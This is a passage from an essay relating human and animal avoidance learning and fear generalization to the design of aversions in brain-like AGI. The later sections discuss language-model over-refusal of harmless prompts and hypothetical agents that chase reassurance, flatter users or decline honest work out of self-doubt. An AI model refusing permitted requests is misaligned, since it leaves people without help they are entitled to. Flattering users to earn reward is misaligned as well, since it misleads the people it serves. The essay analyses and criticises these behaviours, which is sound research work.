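*Acquisition and Extinction of Human Avoidance Behavior* (Sheynin, Beck and colleagues, 2014) reports what looks like the reverse. In the study, 122 students played a game in which they earned points by shooting at an enemy spaceship. Every 20 seconds, two coloured rectangles appeared as a warning, and five seconds later a bomb began taking away the player's points. Players could protect themselves by moving into a corner of the screen, but they could not shoot from there. For half of the players, two lights appeared in the safe period after each bomb. After 12 rounds, the bombs and lights stopped, but the warnings continued for 12 more rounds.

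Women who had the lights learned to hide during the warning more slowly than women without them, while men learned at about the same rate either way. In the rounds without bombs, players who had had the lights stopped hiding sooner. Both effects were small. In an analysis Sheynin and colleagues ran after seeing the pattern, the lights accounted for about 8% of the variation in how much women hid during learning. For the rounds without bombs, a player's earlier hiding accounted for 43% of the variation, and adding the lights raised this to 45%.

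Unlike Fernando's sound and Fisher and Urcelay's shapes, the lights came whether or not the player had hidden. A player who sat through every explosion still got them, so they gave no particular reason to hide. Rescorla and LoLordo's safety tone also came regardless of what the animal did, and it too reduced avoidance. Sheynin and colleagues suggest that the lights relaxed the women and that this carried over into the warning period. Similarly, in rat experiments, safety signals have often sped up learning when they depended on the response and have not done so when they came regardless of it.

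The faster extinction has a different explanation, since the lights were no longer there. Fernando's rats also pressed less when the sound was removed. Sheynin and colleagues favour the idea that the missing lights marked a change of circumstances, so what players had learned about the bombs no longer seemed to apply. The lights might also have been a reward for hiding after all, which players lost when the lights stopped.

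The simulations in *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* (2015) support the second explanation, at least for rats. They extend the actor-critic model of Myers and colleagues to an experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which a light flashed during the three safe minutes between trials. When the light and the shocks stopped, female rats trained with the light stopped avoiding faster than females trained without it. The light made no difference in males. The model reproduced this pattern when simulated females had twice the penalty for shocks and a critic that learned five times more slowly.

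The model has no positive rewards, only penalties for shocks and lever presses, yet its critic gave the light a positive value. As in the example of the tone and the light, this happened because the critic adds up the values of the stimuli present. The test box has a negative value because shocks happen there. The box is much less bad when the light is on, so the light must have a positive value that offsets part of the box's negative value.

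The light also came regardless of the response in this experiment, but the rats trained for 240 trials and were avoiding the shock on most trials by the end. By then the light almost always followed a press, so it could reinforce pressing nearly as well as if the press had produced it. Players of the spaceship game had only 12 rounds to make that connection. A change of circumstances alone did not explain the model's behaviour. In the simulations, introducing the light for the first time after the shocks had stopped did not make avoidance fade faster, and the effect of losing the light remained when all the simulated rats moved to a new box.

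The light's value also depended on timing. With only 30 seconds between trials, the light acquired a negative value because a new warning signal soon followed it, and removing it made simulated females avoid for longer. Its value was also negative when it came on only in the last 30 seconds of a three-minute break. These predictions are untested, and the model does not fully match real animals, since the light sped up learning in simulated males but not reliably in real ones. Still, the predictions suggest that a stimulus from a safe period becomes a safety signal only if enough safe time follows it.

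These findings are mostly compatible. A safety signal that an animal must earn strengthens the response that earns it, while one that appears regardless of what the animal does lowers fear and weakens avoidance. Removing a signal that has been reinforcing a response also weakens that response. The slower learning in women is harder to explain, because a signal that relaxes people should relax men as well, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of signal in the same human task. Hiding in the game also meant giving up points, so a small drop in fear could have had a larger effect there than in a task where avoidance required only a key press.

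### Relief in an artificial agent

A brain-like AGI whose reward function contains only penalties, such as penalties for harming people, could still learn to be attracted to something. The simulated rats' reward function contained only penalties, and the critic still learned to value a light. Relief is a positive prediction error, so a designer cannot remove it by leaving positive terms out of the reward function.

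The attraction would be harmless if it always led the agent to real safety. In the example, the tone and light together have the correct value of 0. But if the light appears in a place where nothing bad ever happens, the sum is +1, which is better than anything the reward function can deliver. An agent that chose by such sums would go out of its way to be near the light. It would correct the mistake if it kept learning, since each visit would bring less reward than it expected, but safety signals in animals are notably slow to lose their effect this way.

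Fernando and colleagues suggest that a safety signal may be rewarding only in a frightening situation. In an earlier study by Fernando's group, rats did not learn a new response to get a safety signal, although other rats learned one to get a signal for sugar. Fisher and Urcelay's participants did click in a new way to get their safety signal, but the test patterns resembled the dangerous ones, so the participants may still have felt some threat. An agent whose critic only adds up values would not have this limit unless its designers built it in.

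A safety signal is only something that usually accompanies safety, even in a dangerous situation. Thurston and Cassaday argue that people who washed their hands to avoid COVID-19 may have kept washing partly because the smell of soap and alcohol had itself become reassuring, and that such habits could be hard to reverse once the risk fell. Suppose an AGI gets a penalty when it detects that it has upset someone. Calm faces and friendly replies will usually accompany the absence of the penalty, so they will become rewarding. The AGI could get them by treating people well, but also by spending its time with people who never complain, or by repeatedly asking whether everything is all right, as anxious people often do. This differs from learning to avoid detection, because the AGI need not have done anything wrong or be hiding anything.

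A designer could also use relief deliberately. Passive avoidance gives a learner little feedback, because refraining from a lie produces no click and no change of scene. An explicit all-clear after an honest answer would supply the reward at the right moment, and by analogy with the rats it might build a habit of honesty that no longer depended on the penalty. But the all-clear would itself become rewarding, so its trigger would matter a great deal. If it came after every conversation, the AGI would have no more reason to be honest than the spaceship players had to hide. If it came whenever a user seemed satisfied, it would reinforce whatever satisfied users, including flattery. It would reinforce honesty only to the extent that the person or system giving it could tell whether the answer was honest.

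## When avoidance spreads to harmless things

A learner has to generalize from the occasion on which it was penalized to similar ones. No two warning tones are exactly alike, so a rat that feared only one exact tone would soon get a shock after a slightly different one. When fear or avoidance spreads to harmless things that resemble the danger or are linked with it, psychologists call this overgeneralization. The best-known early case is "little Albert", a toddler whom John Watson and Rosalie Rayner taught to fear a white rat by pairing it with an unpleasant sound. They reported in 1920 that he then also feared a rabbit, a fur coat and cotton wool.

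### The generalization gradient

To measure the spread, experimenters teach someone to fear one stimulus and then present others that differ from it in equal steps. Reactions usually weaken as the stimuli become less like the original, and this decline is called the generalization gradient. A shallower gradient means that the fear has spread more widely.

A simple index turns the slope into a single number:

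Index = (average reaction to the in-between stimuli) − (average of the reactions to the danger stimulus and the safe one)

Suppose a person's reaction is 10 to the danger stimulus, 0 to the safe one, and 7, 3 and 1 to three stimuli in between. Her index is the average of the three in-between reactions minus the average of the other two, or 3.67 − 5 = −1.33. Someone whose reactions fall in a straight line, through 7.5, 5 and 2.5, has an index of 0, and someone who reacts with 9, 8 and 6 has an index of about 2.67. A higher index means that fear spreads more widely to the in-between stimuli.

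Lissek, Biggs and colleagues (2008) adapted such gradients, long used in animal research, for people in *Generalization of Conditioned Fear-Potentiated Startle in Humans*. Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010) then applied the method to 19 patients with panic disorder and 19 people with no psychiatric disorder. Participants saw ten rings on a computer screen, with diameters from 2 to 4.7 inches. For half of them, the largest ring came with an electric shock to the wrist and the smallest never did. For the other half, this was reversed. The eight rings in between never came with a shock. To measure fear, the experimenters played a burst of noise while a ring was on the screen and recorded how hard the person blinked, because people startle more strongly when they are afraid.

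To limit the number of trials, the experimenters grouped the eight in-between rings into four pairs, each one step further from the danger ring. Healthy people blinked harder at the danger ring and the nearest pair than at the safe ring, but not reliably harder at the other pairs. The patients blinked harder at the danger ring and the nearest three pairs.

Counting steps this way somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because a reaction that narrowly misses statistical significance counts as no fear. Comparing the shapes of the two gradients is fairer. The healthy group's fear dropped steeply and then levelled off, whereas the patients' fear fell almost in a straight line. That difference was significant (*p* = 0.03), but with only 19 people in each group, the true difference could easily be larger or smaller than the one measured.

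The patients also seemed more afraid in general. They rated the risk of shock higher whichever ring they saw, and even when the screen was blank. During training they had rated the safe ring as riskier and the danger ring as less risky than healthy people did, so they were slower to learn which was which, although they later caught up. *Individual differences in human fear generalization* found the same general rise in fear in earlier studies of anxiety patients, including people with social anxiety disorder whose gradients were not unusually shallow. *Fear conditioning and fear generalization in children and adolescents with anxiety disorders* (Reinhard, Mittermeier and colleagues, 2023) found that anxious young people rated all the stimuli higher than others did, but their gradients had the same shape. Some of what looks like fear spreading widely may therefore be a higher level of fear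 overall.

Pooled results support a modest link between anxiety disorders and wider spread of fear to harmless things. *A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (Cooper, van Dis and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of several disorders, and *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, the plan for a long-term study, describes the increase in patients across such analyses as modest but consistent. Among healthy people the link may be absent. *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety* (Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues, 2025) calculated five indices of spread for two samples of 1,175 and 256 healthy people and found that none was related to anxious traits. It also compared each person's results from the first and second halves of the test, and the agreement was moderate for ratings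 and poor for sweating of the skin. Such an unreliable skin measure can't be expected to predict anxious traits, so the lack of a link in the ratings is stronger evidence than the lack of one in the skin results.

### Giving up harvests

People lose nothing by blinking a little harder at a harmless ring. Van Meurs, Wiggert and colleagues (2014), in *Maladaptive behavioral consequences of conditioned fear-generalization*, tested whether people will also give something up to avoid one. They analysed data from 44 healthy students who played a farmer in a computer game. The farmer could take a short road to his garden, which guaranteed a harvest but could bring a shock, or a long road that was always safe. When he took the long road, there was a three in four chance that birds would eat the crop before he arrived.

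The size of a ring in the middle of the screen indicated whether the short road was dangerous. There were eight sizes, and only the ring at one extreme ever came with a shock. On some trials the farmer took the short road automatically while the experimenters measured the player's startle, and on others the player chose the road. The six in-between sizes formed three pairs this time.

Players avoided the short road far more often at the danger ring than at the safe ring. They also avoided it more often at the pair of harmless rings most like the danger ring, which lost them harvests without protecting them from anything. At the second most similar pair, they avoided the road no more than at the safe ring, although their startle was still raised, so fear spread one step further than avoidance. Players who startled most at a harmless ring also tended to avoid it most, with correlations of 0.49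 for the nearest pair and 0.39 for the next. At the third pair, 35 of the 44 players never avoided the road.

These correlations leave most of the variation in avoidance unexplained, and they don't show that fear caused the avoidance. Still, a reasonable guess is that a weak fear didn't make avoidance worth losing three harvests in four.

According to Wong and Pittig (2020), people with high and low anxiety avoid about equally when they only have to press a button to do so, but anxious people avoid more when it requires a real sacrifice.

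### Spread by meaning

Rings of similar size look alike, but people also avoid things that look nothing like the danger. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by Erik Augustson and Michael Dougher in which only an arbitrary category linked the avoided stimuli to the danger. The experiment used eight stimuli, with A1, B1, C1 and D1 in one category and A2, B2, C2 and D2 in the other. Participants saw one stimulus, such as A1, and chose among three others. The word "correct" appeared if they chose one from the same category, and "wrong" if they chose one from the other category or an irrelevant one. They learned the categories from this feedback, because the stimuli's appearance didn't show which ones belonged together.

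Then B1 came with shock and B2 without it, and participants learned to press a button to avoid the shock. They later pressed more for C1 and D1 than for C2 and D2, even though no shock had ever followed C1 or D1. Later studies have replicated this transfer of avoidance from B1 to C1 and D1.

Avoidance also spreads within categories that people already know, even when it is costly. In *Costly avoidance triggered by categorical fear generalization*, Wong and Pittig taught people to fear some members of a category. The participants then avoided new members of that category but not new members of other categories. Their avoidance declined as they came to expect shock less. A 2024 study, *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization*, also found that precautions spread to new members. Its more anxious participants took more precautions even with members of the safe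 category.

A designer of aversions would have to worry most about this kind of spread. Two lies need not share any words, and a lie can be word for word the same as a line in a play. If a brain-like AGI were penalized for telling a user something false, the penalty would become attached to whatever concept the AGI used to understand what it had done. That concept might be deception, but it might also be saying anything untrue, in which case the AGI would come to dislike writing novels. Or it might be discussing money, if most of the penalized lies had been about money.

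### Why avoidance spreads

Perhaps the learner can't tell the stimuli apart. Someone who mistakes the second-largest ring for the largest one on a third of trials will fear it about a third of the time. Consistent with this, healthy people in the panic study took longer to rate the risk of the rings closest to the danger ring than the risk of the danger ring itself, as one would expect if they were unsure. The patients answered equally fast for both, and Lissek and colleagues concluded that the patients were equally certain of the danger. They also suggested that a ring resembling the danger ring frightens everyone for a moment, and that a closer look normally calms people down. People with panic disorder fear the sensations of fear itself, so their initial fear may grow before a closer look can calm them.

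If avoidance spreads because people confuse harmless stimuli with dangerous ones, practice in telling them apart should reduce it. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* reports that it does, at least in the laboratory. But confusion can't explain Augustson and Dougher's result, because their participants could easily tell C1 from B1.

They may instead have inferred that B1 and C1 shared a cause. After one shock with the largest ring, a participant doesn't know whether the danger belongs to that ring only, to all large rings or to rings in general. The psychologist Roger Shepard argued in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987) that this kind of uncertainty produces a smooth gradient even if the true boundary is sharp. If the participant thinks the danger is as likely to stop as to continue at each step away from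 the largest ring, they will put the chance that a ring is dangerous at 50% one step away, 25% at two and 12.5% at three. Each ring is either dangerous or harmless, and the gradient comes entirely from not knowing where the boundary lies. In Augustson and Dougher's experiment, the participants had just learned that the four stimuli belonged together, so they had good reason to suspect that the danger covered all four.

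Another possibility is that the learner spreads the lesson itself. Theorists can extend the learning rule so that an outcome also changes the values of stimuli similar to the one that came before it:

*V*(similar stimulus) ← *V*(similar stimulus) + *α* × *s* × *δ*

Here *δ* is the prediction error for the original stimulus, and *s*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the update carries over to the look-alike. If *α* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5, one shock lowers the original's value from 0 to −0.2 and the look-alike's to −0.1, though the learner has never met the look-alike.

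In *Value generalization in human avoidance learning* (2018), Agnes Norbury, Trevor Robbins and Ben Seymour fitted models of this kind to the choices of two groups of people, one of 26 and one of 482. They found that part of the spread came from perception and part from value. They could also divide the value part into what people generalized from unpleasant outcomes and what they generalized from neutral ones. Only generalization from unpleasant outcomes was related to how much anxiety and how many intrusive thoughts people reported.

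The separation matters because learning from unpleasant outcomes might generalize more than learning from harmless ones. Suppose the shock is the same, but *s* is 0.5 for unpleasant outcomes and only 0.1 for harmless ones. The experimenter presents the original stimulus without shock until its value returns to 0. The look-alike gains only a tenth of that recovery and stays at −0.08. If *s* were 0.5 in both cases, the look-alike would also have returned to 0. If a person learned in this asymmetric way, curing her fear of one dog would do little to reduce her fear of other dogs.

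### Pessimistic planning

Avoidance can also spread to harmless situations that come before a dangerous one. Sam Zorowitz, Ida Momennejad and Nathaniel Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, traced this to people wrongly doubting that they will avoid the danger later. A person at the start of a path that ends at a cliff has no reason to worry if she trusts herself to turn round before the edge. If she doubts that she will, she has reason to be afraid long before she reaches it.

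Their model evaluates an action by its immediate outcome plus the value of the situation it leads to. An ordinary planner assumes that it will then choose the best available action. The pessimistic planner mixes the best with the worst:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* × [*w* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) + (1 − *w*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *r* is the immediate outcome. The next situation is *s*′, and the max and min are taken over the actions *a*′ available there. The discount factor *γ* makes later outcomes count for less, and *w* is the planner's confidence that it will choose well. When *w* = 1, the equation describes an ordinary planner. The learning rule predates its use for anxiety, and *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* credits it to Chris Gaskett's 2003 work.

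On the cliff path, let going over the edge count as −1 and turning back as 0, with no discounting. At the last point before the edge, the ordinary planner expects to turn back, so that point and every earlier one are worth 0. A planner with *w* = 0.5 values the last point at:

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5

One point further back, the worst action is to walk on to the point with value −0.5, so the value there is −0.25. Before that it is −0.125, and so on. Fear therefore increases gradually along the path toward the cliff, even though the person can tell the points apart and knows exactly where the cliff is. With *w* = 0.9 the values would be −0.1, −0.01 and −0.001, and the fear would hardly reach beyond the last step.

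Zorowitz and colleagues used simulations to show that this one bias can produce exaggerated judgements of threat, as well as avoidance that begins long before any danger. They propose it as a possible explanation for anxious behaviour, but reproducing many symptoms with one equation doesn't show that anxious people compute it. Still, the bias would produce a kind of overgeneralization that practice with look-alikes wouldn't cure, because the planner is right about which things are dangerous but wrong about its own reliability.

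A brain-like AGI that disliked deceiving people could plan in the same way. If it expected that it might slip into a lie during a long negotiation, it could decline to negotiate at all, and so give up a lot of honest work. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how often it actually slips, since an agent that often does is right to have low confidence in itself.

### When it pays to be broad

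Avoiding a wide range of harmless things can be rational. Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) point out that mistaking something dangerous for harmless is worse than mistaking something harmless for dangerous. An animal should therefore accept many false alarms to prevent one miss. In a single encounter, it should avoid the thing whenever the probability of harm multiplied by its severity outweighs the drawbacks of avoiding it. The same rule applied to the dog that weighed a shock against the effort of jumping.

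If the harm is 100 and the loss from avoiding is 1, avoidance is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. If, as assumed earlier, the chance of danger halves with each step, it is about 1.6% at six steps and 0.8% at seven. So a sensible learner avoids rings up to six steps from the one that came with the shock, though nearly all of the furthest ones are harmless. If the loss from avoiding is 10, the threshold rises to 10% and the learner should avoid rings only up to three steps away. If the loss is 40, the learner should avoid only the nearest ring. Learners with the same beliefs about the danger can therefore have shallow or steep gradients of avoidance, depending on how much they lose by avoiding. This might be why the students' startle spread further than their willingness to lose harvests.

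The rule applies to one encounter at a time, and applied again and again it goes wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance that some look-alike is dangerous, and that a dangerous one always does its harm. The learner will meet it 1,000 times. On each occasion the expected harm of approaching is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is more than the 1 that avoiding costs, so the rule recommends avoiding. Over 1,000 encounters the learner pays 1,000. If it instead approached once, it would find out. The test has an expected cost of 2, and there is a 2% chance that the learner will then have to avoid the remaining 999 times. The expected total is:

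2 + 0.02 × 999 ≈ 22

The cautious policy's loss is about 45 times the curious one's. The probability has stayed at 2%, above the threshold, only because the learner has never looked, so it doesn't justify the cautious policy. This is another case of protection from extinction. It is worse for look-alikes than for the original danger because the learner's belief about them never rested on direct experience.

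The argument for testing fails if the harm is large enough. With a 2% chance of a harm of 100,000, one test has an expected loss of 2,000, which is more than the 1,000 lost by avoiding forever. Someone who thinks a mushroom has a 2% chance of being deadly should never eat it. Testing is also unnecessary when the learner can get the evidence another way, such as by watching others or being told. In the farmer game, the students got the evidence without choosing to test, because on some trials the farmer took the short road whatever they wanted and no shock followed the in-between rings. A person who crosses the street at the sight of any dog has no such trials.

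An artificial agent's reward function sets the cost in the rule. If refusing to help carries no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any suspicion that a request involves harm is enough to justify refusing. The people who needed help are worse off, and the agent has no reason to learn which requests are actually harmful. A designer who writes a penalty for harm into the reward function therefore also has to set a roughly proportionate penalty for unnecessary caution. If that penalty is too high, the agent will put other people at risk.

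### Letting uncertainty set the weight of fear

One way to be broad at first and narrow later is to let fear matter less as the learner comes to know its surroundings. This is the purpose of the flexible weight in the model from *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, described earlier. Fear raises the tendency to withdraw, by an amount that depends on how much punishment the learner expects in its present situation:

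Tendency to withdraw = (1 − *F*) × (learned advantage of withdrawing) + *F* × (expected punishment)

The weight *F* lies between 0 and 1. The flexible version sets it by multiplying the average size of its recent prediction errors, whether good or bad, by a constant and capping the result at 1.

In the simulations, the agent crossed a grid 1,000 times to reach a goal worth +1. Some squares on the way were painful (−0.1), and one move in ten went astray. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than with 0.1 but took more steps to reach the goal. With 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because it kept so far from the painful squares that it had trouble finding the goal, and a round didn't end until it did. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with a weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 rather than falling to zero, because moves that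 sometimes go astray never become fully predictable.

In another simulation, the agent could go to a small reward on one side or a larger one beyond a patch of painful squares. The larger reward was slightly better even after accounting for the pain. An agent without the fear system went to both about equally often, and the more weight fear had, the less the agent learned about the larger reward. The paper treats a high fixed weight as a possible model of anxiety. On this view, anxious people may struggle because their fear doesn't recede when the world becomes predictable, which would call for a different treatment from fear that is simply too strong.

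The human evidence is weaker. In virtual reality, 28 people met jellyfish of four colours and had to touch or withdraw from each one to avoid a shock. For two of the colours, shocks came at random in the first half of the 240 trials, whatever the person did. In the second half, the right response usually prevented them. Simple counts of wrong withdrawals and slow approaches showed no significant effect of fear. The support comes from model fitting, where a model with a flexible weight described people's choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed weight. But uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so any influence that fades with practice could have produced a similar result. The paper acknowledges that a stringent test would also need cues that become less certain.

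The simulation also doesn't fully capture the problem of harmless look-alikes. Each round continued until the agent reached the goal, so it couldn't stay at home and kept collecting the experience that made its world predictable. An agent that is free to decline a task gets no surprises from it and learns nothing about it. Fading fear therefore helps a learner that keeps going near the things it fears, but not one that has stopped, which needs the most help. The model's constant also had to be tuned separately for each grid.

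### Language models that refuse too much

The closest parallel to overgeneralization in existing AI is over-refusal, in which a language model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. After a model has learned to imitate text, its developers train it further, partly to refuse to help with crimes or weapons. Like training an animal with shocks, this covers a limited number of cases, and the model has to generalize to the rest.

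*XSTest*, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023, tests for this problem with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones for contrast. A typical harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the harmless prompts outright. The researchers attributed this to excessive sensitivity to particular words. Avoidance had spread along the wrong dimension, since the word "kill" is a poor guide to whether anyone will get hurt. The models they tested are now obsolete, so the results are useful mainly as a clear example of the failure.

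Another study from that year resembles a conditioning experiment more closely, because it varied the amount of safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Federico Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples to a model's training data. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the total, made the model much safer. When they added too many, it began to refuse harmless requests that looked unsafe.

Later tests were larger and harder. In 2025, Justin Cui and colleagues presented *OR-Bench*, a set of 80,000 harmless prompts that are likely to provoke refusals, and tested 32 models on parts of it. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally also refused more of the harmless ones. Much of the difference between models was therefore in how cautious they were, as if they had different thresholds in the avoidance rule. A model better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart would refuse more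 harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones.

Training on borderline harmless cases aims to keep avoidance from spreading to them. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Liwei Jiang and colleagues assembled 262,000 training examples that included both harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them. Models trained on a suitable mixture learned to refuse the harmful requests without refusing the harmless ones too often. This is much like discrimination training in people, in which the learner encounters a harmless look-alike and finds that nothing bad follows.

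Developers have since reported low rates of unnecessary refusals. Anthropic announced in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer of them than its predecessor. In the system card, or safety report, published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it put refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects well below 1%. Anthropic tested its own models on prompts it chose, and its figures can't be compared with results from *OR-Bench*, whose prompts were picked because they tend to provoke refusals.

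Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows that one kind of error can be greatly reduced with little increase in the other. The classifiers are separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of both forbidden and permitted requests, where recipes for mustard are permitted, for example, but not recipes for mustard gas. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, and refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

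A language model's refusals are only partly analogous to avoidance. A refusal may look like fear of a look-alike ring without involving any learned fear, since similar errors can have different causes. Most language models also don't learn from their conversations after release, so a refusal doesn't preserve itself by preventing new learning, as a dog's jump does. It persists only until the developers retrain the model. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, so its mistaken avoidance could spread or fade without anyone deciding that it should.

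The comparison is most useful for showing where the correcting evidence comes from. In each of these cases, people rather than the refusing model wrote or chose the harmless look-alikes, or set up the process that produced them, and decided which answers were right. The developers of a brain-like AGI could do the same during its training, and should probably start before its avoidance becomes so thorough that it never meets such cases by itself. They would need to identify the harmless cases, and their reward function would need a way to distinguish them from harmful ones.

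## What an innate aversion to harm or deception could respond to

A penalty in a reward function needs a trigger. Pain has its own sensors, but people have no innate sensors for another person's injury or for a lie. Each brain has to learn the concepts of harm and deception, so evolution could not attach a penalty to them as directly as it did to bodily damage.

### The grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols in a thinking system connect to the things they stand for. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes how the problem arises for innate drives. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of someone whose work he admires feels ashamed. According to Byrnes's theory, this feeling depends on a signal from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which have no representation of scientists or admiration.

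In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes compares what the cortex learns to a vast number of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". One pattern might mean that a friend is in pain, and another that someone is lying to her. The programmer of a brain-like AGI would also have to work with unlabelled patterns. She couldn't just subtract 1 from the reward whenever the agent deceives someone, because the code would have no variable for deception. The trained agent might have an excellent concept of deception, but it would be spread over millions of unlabelled connections, and probably over different ones if she trained the agent again.

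A designer can either penalize something that sensors can detect and that usually accompanies harm or deception, or find a way to connect the reward function to the learned concept of harm or deception. Evolution seems to have done some of both for harm.

### Harm aversion in rats and people

In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) let a rat choose between two levers that each delivered one sugar pellet. One lever was stiffer than the other, and most rats came to prefer one side. The experimenters then set the preferred lever so that each press also gave a one-second shock through the floor to a rat in the next compartment, behind a transparent, perforated divider. This is a passive avoidance task in which another rat receives the shock.

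Over three days, the 24 rats as a group moved away from the lever that shocked their neighbour. Nine of them showed a statistically reliable change, reducing their use of that lever by between 25% and 80%. In a control condition, the neighbours got the same number of shocks whichever lever the rat pressed, and none of the eight rats switched. So the switching depended on the link between the rat's own action and the shock, not just on having a distressed neighbour.

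The aversion was limited. Rats still tended to switch when the harmful lever gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, but none of 11 rats switched when the harmful lever gave three. Rats that had settled into a strong preference after about 480 extra training trials did not switch as a group either, which fits the earlier evidence that habits respond poorly to a change in consequences. Rats that had never felt a shock also showed no reliable change. Rats switched less when the experimenters silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, a region with neurons that respond both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's distress.

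It is less clear what the rats were reacting to. Rats that hesitated before collecting their pellet after a shock tended to switch more, but the loudness of the victim's squeaks, its high-pitched distress calls and its freezing did not predict which rats would switch. The rats may have wanted to spare their neighbour or only to spare themselves an upsetting scene. Christian Keysers, one of the senior researchers, says in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats* that he doesn't know which. The difference is important to a designer because soundproofing the divider would satisfy the second motive completely, even though the neighbour would still be shocked.

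The strength of the effect also varies with the task. The review *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later version by Hess and colleagues in which one lever gave food and shocked the neighbour, while the other did neither. Females tended to deliver more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no sex difference.

The psychologist James Blair proposed a mechanism of this kind for people in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995). In some social animals, an attacker stops when its opponent shows a sign of submission. Blair suggested that people have a similar innate tendency to stop what they are doing and withdraw when they see or hear signs of distress, such as a sad face or crying. A child who hits another child and sees him cry would then learn, by Pavlovian conditioning, to feel uneasy at the thought of hitting. The crying corresponds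 to the shock in the two-compartment box, and the thought of hitting corresponds to the tone.

Blair used the theory to explain psychopathy. Most people think hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair predicted that psychopaths, who on his theory lack the response to distress, would not make this distinction, and the psychopathic offenders he tested did not. But in 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave prisoners a version of his test in which they could not do well just by calling everything wrong, and overall psychopathy scores did not predict performance.

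Harm aversion in people does not require a distressed victim. In *Simulating Murder*, Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2012) asked volunteers to perform pretended acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. Although the volunteers knew the acts were harmless, their peripheral blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, more than when they watched someone else perform such acts or did something equally strenuous but innocent. Some of this may be embarrassment at doing something so odd to a stranger. But if the reaction is an aversion to harm, it responds to what the act looks and feels like to the person performing it, not to a belief that somebody will suffer. Reaching for a knife would trigger such an aversion, but signing an order that closes a hospital probably would not.

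### Sympathy Reward

People also care about suffering that they only hear about. Byrnes tries to explain this with what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he calls part of its effect Sympathy Reward, which is pleasure at the thought that a friend or an admired person is feeling good, and displeasure at the thought that they are feeling bad.

The circuit begins with crude innate detectors in the brainstem. Byrnes's simplest example is a detector for skittering spiders that makes a person jittery. It makes mistakes, reacting to harmless centipedes and missing a venomous spider that sits still. A learning circuit, which he calls a short-term predictor, learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come just before the jitters. After some experience it responds to the word "spider" or to the thought of one behind the sofa, and its output can cause the jitters without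 the detector. The innate reaction is then attached to a learned concept, although nobody ever labelled that concept.

Byrnes proposes that people also have innate detectors for other people, including their faces, voices, gait and touch. These all switch on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A predictor trained on the flag learns to switch it on when a person merely comes to mind. Marblestone describes a computer model of infant vision that bootstraps in a similar way. The model, published by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman in 2012, starts with a simple detector for one object moving another. It uses this to learn what hands look like, and then uses hands to learn where people are looking.

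The brain also has to detect what the other person feels. Other predictors learn from a person's own experience which patterns in the cortex go with being in pain or being pleased. Byrnes suggests that when the flag comes on, attention to one's own body drops for a fraction of a second. Any pain pattern active in that moment therefore comes from thinking about the other person, and the predictors trained on one's own pain respond to it.

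With much detail left out, the circuit amounts to a product of four numbers:

Reward = *G* × *F* × *A* × *P*

*G* is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off. *F* runs from +1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy. *A* is how important the encounter feels, and *P* is how the other person seems to feel, from −1 for misery to +1 for delight. If a friend seems to be in considerable pain (*P* = −0.8) and the encounter is moderately important (*A* = 0.5), the reward is:

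1 × 1 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4

The same pain in an enemy gives +0.4, which is spite. Byrnes thinks a designer could avoid spite by fixing *F* at a positive value.

This arrangement also explains why concern for absent people doesn't fade. Suppose a learner reacts to an unseen spider only because the situation resembles seeing one, and its value starts at −0.5. The innate detector doesn't detect the unseen spider, so the outcome *r* is 0 each time. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value shrinks to about −0.05 after ten encounters, and the learner comes to treat unseen spiders as almost harmless. In Byrnes's scheme, the predictor supplies a real penalty whenever the learner believes a spider is near. If that penalty is −0.5, the value stays at −0.5. A friend's illness in another country can keep hurting for the same reason. The scheme makes the distinction between a fixed *r* and a learned *V*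 less clear, because part of *r* now comes from a circuit that has learned. The designer must therefore decide whether that circuit should keep learning.

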